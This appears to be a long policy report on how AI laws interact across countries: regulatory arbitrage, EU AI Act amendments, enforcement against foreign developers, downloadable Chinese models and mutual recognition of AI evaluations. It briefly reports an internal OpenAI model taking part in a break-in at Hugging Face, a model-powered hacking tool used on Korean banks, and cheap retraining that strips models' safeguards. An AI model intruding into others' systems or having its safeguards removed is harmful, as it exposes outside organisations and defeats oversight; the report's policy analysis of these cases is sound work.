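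The cases here do not show that a company's threat to leave caused a government to weaken its AI law. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law. He withdrew the remark within days, the EU then adopted duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after warnings about the bill, but he gave other reasons for the veto and signed SB 53 a year later. Lawmakers may still hold back because they expect such threats, which would leave little public trace.

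Unfinished standards are a good explanation for the EU's delay. A maker of hiring software would have had to guess how much accuracy or record-keeping was enough. Orrick calls the standards a major challenge and says they helped cause the delay. But they do not explain the lower fines for mid-sized companies or the narrower definition of a safety component. Those changes reduce companies' costs whether or not the standards are ready.

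The EU also gave more relief to machinery makers and mid-sized companies, many of them European, than to the firms best able to leave. It did not delay enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, which most affect large American developers. A race to attract mobile businesses should have produced the opposite pattern. Because the AI Act applies mainly according to where a product is sold, Europe would also win little of an American developer's business by relaxing it. The amendments make more sense as an attempt to lower costs for firms already in Europe. Such changes can still reduce protection, but the EU could have made them even if every other country had kept its rules unchanged.

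### A race for power instead of business

Governments may also compete for technological leadership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. If every government accepts that belief, each relaxes its rules, none gains a lasting advantage and all face more dangerous technology. A place-of-sale rule offers less protection against this kind of race, because a government that thinks safety tests slow its own developers has a reason to drop them even if no company threatens to move.

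Abiri rejects three assumptions that he says the case for deregulation needs: that the resulting lead would last, that rules slow developers substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he sees little value in a brief speedup. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also expects hostile states and criminals to gain the same capabilities soon after anyone develops them, which would leave every country exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

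Abiri's argument about the lead is strong if the benefits of AI come gradually. Someone who thinks a few months' advantage could decide which country controls much more powerful systems will not accept it. The claim that regulation helps innovation has weaker support, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules. Those studies suggest that regulation often costs less than companies predict, but making a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model is different from limiting factory smoke.

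Politicians and companies do use the language Abiri describes. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. But such statements are better evidence of what politicians and lobbyists think will persuade people than of why a particular legislature voted as it did. Congress, for example, heard the argument about China and still twice declined to override state AI laws.

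### Were the first laws badly designed?

Some of the changes would have made sense even without foreign competition. Europe set a date for its high-risk rules before anyone had written the standards. Brazil's Senate gave powers to an agency it may not have had the right to empower. South Korea's law left a bank unsure whether it was an AI business. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar whom Bologa cites, sees the AI Act as a patchwork that even European lawyers struggle to interpret. Amending early rules with such faults can make them more effective.

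The EU amendments contain both repairs, which should leave people with about as much protection as before or more, and concessions to industry, which take some away. The AI Office can now supervise a company's model and the chatbot built on it together, which closes a gap in supervision between European and national officials. Moving machinery into its own law may also be a repair, if the Commission writes equivalent duties there. The delay reduces protection because it lets more products qualify for the permanent exemption for unchanged older systems.

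Some proposals in the Korean debate would amend the law without loosening it. Kang wanted clearer duties for companies that use AI internally. At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident caused by an AI agent. He also wanted lawmakers to connect the Act to compensation for victims, and advised them to estimate the costs and benefits of new rules before adopting them. With better planning of that kind, the EU might have avoided postponing its rules days before they were due to start.

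### The response to sexual deepfakes

Governments tightened their rules fastest after an obvious harm. In January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations, all without waiting for the others to act first. X's owner restricted the feature. In March, the EU's member governments and the Parliament each added a ban to the amendments. The Commission's original proposal had no such ban.

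As with thalidomide and the PIP implants, officials could trace harm to people at home back to a product, and this time it happened in many countries at once. Governments also gave up very little by banning such images, because few companies depend on selling them and almost no voters want them. Rules against rarer and larger dangers cost developers more and have to be in place before anyone is harmed.

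## Can AI developers escape strict rules by working or selling from elsewhere?

A strict AI law protects fewer people if developers can arrange their work so that the law doesn't apply to them. Biotech companies do something similar when they take early drug trials to Australia. AI developers have more ways to do it, because they can train a model on one continent, run it on another and let people on a third download it.

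### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. The government can then tolerate evasion or enforce harder, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

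The developer in the earlier example earned 30 a year in the strict market and would spend 8 to comply. Suppose it ignores the law and faces a fine of 40. If it has no office or bank account in the country, the regulator may have only a 10% chance of collecting. The expected fine is then 4, which is less than the cost of complying. If the regulator also has a 50% chance of shutting the product out of the market, the developer expects to lose another 15, and complying is cheaper. A company that sells nothing in the country can ignore the threat of being shut out.

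Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many countries regulate: separate national regimes that tolerate some arbitrage, harmonisation, a Brussels effect, or markets so divided that companies need different products for each. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules in areas such as computing and training data but cooperate where they benefit. They also think that looser American policy may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. Lancieri and colleagues explain why firms might evade rules or move, but don't measure how many have. The table shows how far existing laws cover each route.

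| Route | EU AI Act | California's and New York's frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Train abroad, sell locally | Applies | Apply to developers above the thresholds |
| Serve users from abroad | Applies | Apply to developers above the thresholds |
| Publish a model for download | Applies, with lighter duties for many open models | Apply to developers above the thresholds |
| Use a model only inside the company | Disputed | Apply in part |
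| Move the company but keep selling | Applies | Probably still apply |

### Training and selling across borders

The AI Act applies where a model is sold, so it still covers a developer that trains a general-purpose model in Texas and sells it in Europe. Under European Commission guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

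Copyright law is easier to escape by training abroad, because it usually depends on where the copying takes place. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The EU tried to close this gap in the AI Act. Developers that sell models in Europe must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever they trained the models. Like the European rules on leg-hold traps, this requirement makes sale in Europe depend partly on how the product was made.

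The Act reaches further for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as hiring software. Article 2, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, also covers foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU. If a Spanish employer sends job applications to a Canadian contractor that ranks them with AI software, the contractor is covered even though it runs the software in Canada. But this clause refers only to systems, so it doesn't cover a developer that only supplies a model. The high-risk duties that would apply to hiring software don't begin until December 2027.

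A developer can instead try to stay out of Europe. The law firm Weil advises American model providers that want to avoid the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the duties then shift to any company that builds the model into a product for Europe. A French start-up could become responsible for documenting a training run it never saw, which would discourage most start-ups from using the model this way.

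Fritz and Giardini, who run Digital Policy Alert, warn that firms may exclude whole markets because complying with different national rules is too complicated. People in the strict country would lose access to the product, as European iPhone owners did with Siri AI, but the developer would no longer be selling to them under laxer rules.

A government can quickly stop a remotely hosted model if it has power over the developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, which it could do because they ran on computers it controlled.

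### Using a model without selling it

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. According to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access to a company's code and computers.

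AI models that a developer uses only internally can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, but lawyers disagree about how much internal use this exempts. Pistillo argues that the Act could cover an American developer whose staff in an EU office use an internal system, because it applies to companies that put a system into service for their "own use in the Union". The Commission's guidelines also count using a model in internal processes as one way of placing it on the market. Weil reads the guidelines as exempting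 an internal model only if it isn't essential to providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might fail the first condition.

If Pistillo is right, a developer could still improve its chances of avoiding the Act by denying its European staff access to the model. That would cost very little, and European officials would have trouble checking whether it had done so.

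California and New York cover internal use directly. Kwon and Casper report that both states require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of its risks. But officials don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify the summaries. Some duties also apply only if a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and the laws leave this and other important terms undefined.

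### Moving the company

A developer that moves its headquarters out of the EU but keeps selling models there must appoint a representative in the EU. Article 54 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to keep the model's technical documents for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU already used such representatives in other laws, including those on privacy and medical devices.

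The representative gives officials someone to contact in Europe, but Article 54 doesn't require the representative to pay the developer's fines. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that in its first requests for information, the AI Office assumed foreign providers had already appointed a representative.

In the United States, California's SB 53 identifies large developers by their computing power and revenue, regardless of where they earned that revenue. New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, such as those developed or used there. State courts also need a link between the company and the state, which regular sales to local customers would normally provide. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would therefore probably remain subject to SB 53 as long as it kept selling to Californians.

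### Fining a company with no local assets

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It is not known to have paid any of the €90.5 million total. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, describes the case as a test of Europe's enforcement tools and says the test is going badly.

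Britain fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police, but a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). British privacy law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview argues that the law doesn't apply because its technology doesn't do this, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

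European officials have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined too. Such action can keep Clearview out of the European market, but it doesn't remove Europeans' faces from the company's database.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had more to lose because Europeans used its chatbot. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the company in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content. App stores gave officials leverage over a foreign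 developer, much as ports give them leverage over foreign-flagged ships.

The Commission is using similar leverage to enforce its December 2026 ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has asked Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms. The apps' makers may be small and hard to find, but the platforms have offices and large revenues in Europe.

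Fines can take years to collect even from companies with local assets. Ireland's data protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. But the Irish authority is much more likely to eventually collect from Google than the Dutch authority is to collect from Clearview.

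The Commission's most useful power over AI models is probably to exclude them from the market. In September 2026, one of its spokesmen said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it would first need to identify the dangerous models, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

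### Has anyone moved because of safety rules?

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article by the head of the United Nations University, warns that developers might move to countries with fewer restrictions if they find safety audits too burdensome, but it gives no example of one that did. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the technology trade association ACT, predicts that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies Europe's digital rules. There seems to be no documented case of a leading developer moving its training or headquarters to escape an AI safety law.

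AI companies do move work across borders, but usually for reasons other than escaping safety rules. Elon Musk's xAI, then based in California, built its main data centre in Memphis, where it found an empty factory and could get power quickly. OpenAI has planned large data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi, where it could obtain energy, land and investment. Chinese developers have rented computers in other countries to use advanced chips that the United States won't let them import. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict such remote access (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Those developers were avoiding a legal limit on their access to chips rather than a safety requirement.

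Companies have also moved their headquarters. Manus, which makes AI agents, left China for Singapore in 2025 after taking American investment, apparently to deal more easily with foreign investors and suppliers. American technology companies have long put their European headquarters in Ireland for tax reasons. Musk said in 2024 that he would move X and SpaceX from California to Texas because of a California law about transgender pupils. The following month he supported SB 1047, the AI safety bill that OpenAI said would drive engineers away.

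The companies that warned they might leave have mostly stayed. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice two years after Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe, and it announced a Munich office in 2025. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich that November, a few months after the EU AI Act's rules for AI models took effect. Both companies kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California passed SB 53.

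This is good evidence that the laws passed so far have not driven large developers away. It is weaker evidence about stricter laws, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 demands less. Small companies may also have decided not to start in Europe, which would be hard to detect. The AI Act gives developers little reason to move their training, but a licence requirement for large training runs, such as the one *Certified Safe* proposes, might give them more.

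### Chinese models that anyone can download

The leading Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can then run these models without the developer's help and retrain them to remove their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, puts the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars.

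European law only partly covers these models. The AI Act exempts free, open models from the duty to appoint a representative unless they pose a systemic risk, which the EU presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each fragment, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. But if the developer has no European assets and gives the model away, officials have no sales they can threaten to block.

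American companies already use Chinese models widely. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025, the US Commerce Department examined adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. By July 2026, American officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban, including limits on government purchases and security warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). As of October, the government had not imposed a blanket ban (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). By November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

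Controls like those on imported goods could limit ordinary business use of untested models. A government could forbid banks and hospitals to use these models, and order cloud companies and download sites to remove them. Most companies would obey because they have local assets and reputations to protect. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The Entity List alone would do little, since Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on it and anyone can download its newest model.

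Import controls would do much less to stop criminals. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force since January, but neither that law nor a ban on importing the model could have stopped an attacker who had downloaded it in another country. Blocking the next shipment, as the FDA could do when it found contaminated heparin, would not work for a published model, because each copy can be used indefinitely and copied again.

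The developer's own government has more power, but only before the developer publishes the model's weights. China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. That would help other countries even if its motives were commercial or military. Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Advanced chips are one chokepoint, since a developer needs them to train the next model.

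Other countries can also prepare for models they can't keep out. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable at cyberattacks of any downloadable model so far. If such gaps recur, banks and software makers will have a few months to use the restricted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable.

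## Could governments accept one another's AI tests and audits?

A developer that complies with the law everywhere may have to show several governments that the same model is safe. If governments accepted one another's tests, the developer could show this once, and officials could spend their time on models that nobody had examined. Medical regulators accepted each other's factory inspections more readily than each other's approvals because competent inspectors usually agree about the facts, but competent AI testers may not.

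### Recognition clauses

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The Act's preamble asks the Commission to seek such agreements. The EU already has agreements on product testing with Japan, Canada, the United States and others, but they cover older categories of goods, and none seems to extend to the AI Act yet. If the medical device section of the 1998 EU-US agreement is any guide, a new agreement could take years to start working.

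Even with an agreement, Article 39 would cover little. Most makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, may assess their own products. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI inside products such as medical devices. They do not assess general-purpose models, whose developers do their own testing and answer to the AI Office. A Canadian laboratory could therefore certify a face-recognition system for Europe, but no laboratory, Canadian or European, could certify a frontier model.

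California's SB 53 has a narrower clause that lets state officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule if it is about as strict as California's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule then also meets the state requirement. The clause does not cover foreign rules.

### Getting the same result twice

The clearest evidence on whether AI tests are repeatable comes from a network of public institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

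In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same school maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. It scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each team first showed the model eight worked examples, and two teams used the same eight. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the differences to how the software picked out the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

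The teams differed again on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, this time because they had made different choices. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had told it to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, this one would need them according to the American test but not the other two, though no team had made a mistake. This problem is more serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because a tester who makes less effort tends to find less danger.

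A second joint test, in early 2025, compared models across languages. Reviewers had detailed grading guides but still found room for interpretation, even within one language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, examined AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. One half of it used about 1,500 tasks to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that human reviewers disagreed with one grader about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient than the humans.

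The other half tested hacking skills. The agents ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. Raising a setting that controls randomness made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Two laboratories that agreed on a setting would get comparable numbers, but might underestimate one of the models.

The institutes ran these small exercises, on models that are now old, to find problems with their methods. The maths test suggests teams can remove some differences by working together. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found only three published joint tests, and the network has since turned to written guidance. Its members finished their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice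 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells outside evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. Evaluators may give models different instructions to find the most each can do, but should record every change. The document covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, which are the tests that regulators of frontier models most need. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

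Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each joint test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and Canada translated and analysed results, but there is no record that either ran a model. The documents don't show whether they chose those roles. A government that has never run such a test will find it harder to judge another government's.

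### Common standards and reporting forms

Technical standards could settle some of these choices in advance. The EU asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that date and still had not finished the set when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Until they do, a foreign laboratory has no agreed European specification to test against.

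The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. A company that wants a certificate hires a private auditor, who checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for at least some of their services. The certificate covers management methods, so it can be useful in many countries, but two certified developers can still release models with very different dangers. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warned of two common failures: companies may display a certificate without following the practices it covers, and a scheme may not achieve its goals. For the AI Act, European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard that focuses more on the risks a product poses to people.

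Governments have also published tables that match one framework to another. In October 2023 the American standards agency NIST and Singapore's IMDA matched NIST's AI risk framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. A company that has used AI Verify can look up which American recommendations it has already followed. This saves work, but both frameworks are voluntary, so neither government gave up any power to decide for itself.

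The G7 reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, works in a similar way. Companies answer standard questions about how they find risks, test models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standard questions make companies' answers easier to compare, but the OECD does not verify them, so regulators still have to check whether they are true.

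### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much more ambitious plan. An international organisation would certify countries that had adopted minimum safety standards for AI and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

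The plan relies on trade for enforcement. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them advanced chips. A country might have to put these restrictions into its own law to get certified. Governments often hope that somebody else will punish a rule-breaker, but these restrictions would apply automatically unless governments changed the rules. Aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits how countries supervise their airlines and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short.

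Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for large training runs, AI companies and large data centres. The trade restrictions would discourage developers from moving their training to an uncertified country to avoid these licences, because they would then lose access to the markets of certified countries.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Powerful countries' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and these countries might use the organisation to learn about rivals' technology. If one large market left, others might drop their trade restrictions. Software is also harder to control than physical goods, as the spread of downloadable Chinese models shows.

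Lancieri and colleagues discuss harmonisation in general, not this plan, but they think a global regime is unlikely soon because governments treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and geopolitical competition. They also fear that companies could push governments to harmonise around weak rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives some support to the first point, even though it demands much less than a licensing agreement would. Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that negotiators kept the text flexible to attract more countries. They also exempted most private-sector activity, and China was absent.

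The plan also assumed that the leading countries would soon license AI development. Three years later, neither the EU nor the US federal government requires a licence to train a model. Both would fail the suggested standards, and any country that enforced the trade ban would lose access to most of the leading models. The organisation could start with easier standards, such as safety testing and incident reports, but certification would then offer less protection. Trager and colleagues also suggest beginning with a small group of countries. That would be easier to negotiate, but an import ban would put little pressure on other countries unless the group included some large markets.

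### Anchors and hooks

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, tries to connect existing rules instead of replacing them. It calls a document that others build on an "anchor" and the documents that build on it "hooks". The G7 reporting framework is the main example of an anchor. If a national law required the same information in the same terms, a developer could reuse its G7 answers and add only what else the law required.

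The framework has no enforcement of its own. If a developer breaks a law that builds on an anchor, only the government that passed the law can punish the developer. This makes the framework easy for governments to accept, but it also means linking documents won't make a weak rule stronger.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Brookings dialogue in April 2026 at which officials and experts discussed the proposal. Participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They also worried that harmonised rules would drift towards the lowest common denominator, and wanted countries to stay free to set stricter ones. One participant pointed out that technical systems need to exchange information, while laws only need to be compatible. If officials confuse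 the two, they may present a political choice as a technical necessity.

### One evaluation for Europe, New York and Illinois

Suppose a developer covered by the EU, New York and Illinois laws finishes a new model in 2028. For the EU, it tests whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. The EU's code of practice requires tests to be reproducible and generally requires some outside testing, so the developer hires a laboratory to do part of the work. It sends the AI Office a report, then offers the same material in New York, where it must publish a safety framework, and in Illinois, where it needs an independent audit every year.

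| Part of the European file | Use in New York | Use in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the risks and test methods | Most of it can go into the published framework, without details that would help an attacker | The auditor can use it |
| Test results and logs | They can support what the framework says, for the version tested | The auditor can use them after checking a sample |
| Outside laboratory's report | The developer can cite it | It is evidence for the audit but doesn't replace it |
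| Conclusion that the risk is acceptable | It does not bind state officials | It does not bind the auditor |
| Procedure for reporting incidents | The developer must adapt it to the 72-hour deadline | The developer must adapt it to Illinois's rules |

The laboratory's report can't replace the Illinois audit because the laboratory examined one model, while the auditor has to examine the developer. A developer could have a well-tested model and still have ignored its own safety procedures for much of the year.

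Similar duties to report incidents may also need separate work because their deadlines differ. The EU code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but ten days to report a death. If a developer lost control of a model and somebody died, a report on the eighth day could be on time in the EU and late in New York. The developer could avoid this by meeting the shortest deadline everywhere.

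Each regulator would need to know which version of the model the laboratory tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, and how hard the testers tried to bypass them. Regulators would also need to know about the laboratory itself. Adan and colleagues describe an existing standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, which covers whether they had enough access, computing power and time, and whether they could choose their methods and decide how to present the results.

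The AI Office can ask for the full file and test the model itself, so it most needs to know whether the laboratory was competent and had enough access. People in New York who read only the published framework need to know who paid the laboratory and whether the developer could block or edit its findings. Illinois officials should also ask whether the auditor did the original testing, because it would then be checking its own work.

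### Choosing the easiest assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they select. That is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test models. But if several governments accepted the same certificate, a developer would gain more by choosing a lenient assessor. Manufacturers had the same incentive when a certificate from one notified body (an approved assessor) let them sell throughout the EU.

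Suppose nine out of ten laboratories miss a particular danger 10% of the time, and the tenth misses it 50% of the time. If a regulator picked the laboratory at random, a model with that danger would pass 14% of the time. If the developer knew which laboratory was weakest and chose it, the model would pass 50% of the time.

Even if the weak laboratory were removed, a developer could secretly hire ten good ones, each of which misses the danger 10% of the time, and submit only a favourable report. If the laboratories' mistakes were independent, the developer would have a 65% chance of getting at least one favourable report. Regulators who accept outside tests therefore need to know about every laboratory the developer hired, including those whose reports it did not submit.

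Leniency is also harder to detect in AI testing than it was with the fake hip. Three government teams with no reason to favour the developer got scores more than nine points apart on the reading test, so a low score for a dangerous ability may come from a careless tester or from a reasonable choice of method. Food and medical laboratories often have to analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know. AI regulators could similarly give laboratories a model with known dangerous abilities and see which abilities they find.

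The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them, so they would depend less on developers. Singapore has started accrediting outside testers, according to Tanner and colleagues. But if each country accredits its own laboratories and accepts everyone else's, developers may look for the country with the easiest accreditation. The medical Single Audit Program avoided some of this risk because its member regulators vetted the auditors together.

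Governments could also rely on one another's public institutes, which don't compete for developers' fees. But they may still have a reason to be careful about what they publish. The British institute, for example, can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The EU's AI Office can demand access but has only a small evaluation unit. If the two worked together, the AI Office could obtain the model and British testers could help examine it, while the EU kept the final decision.
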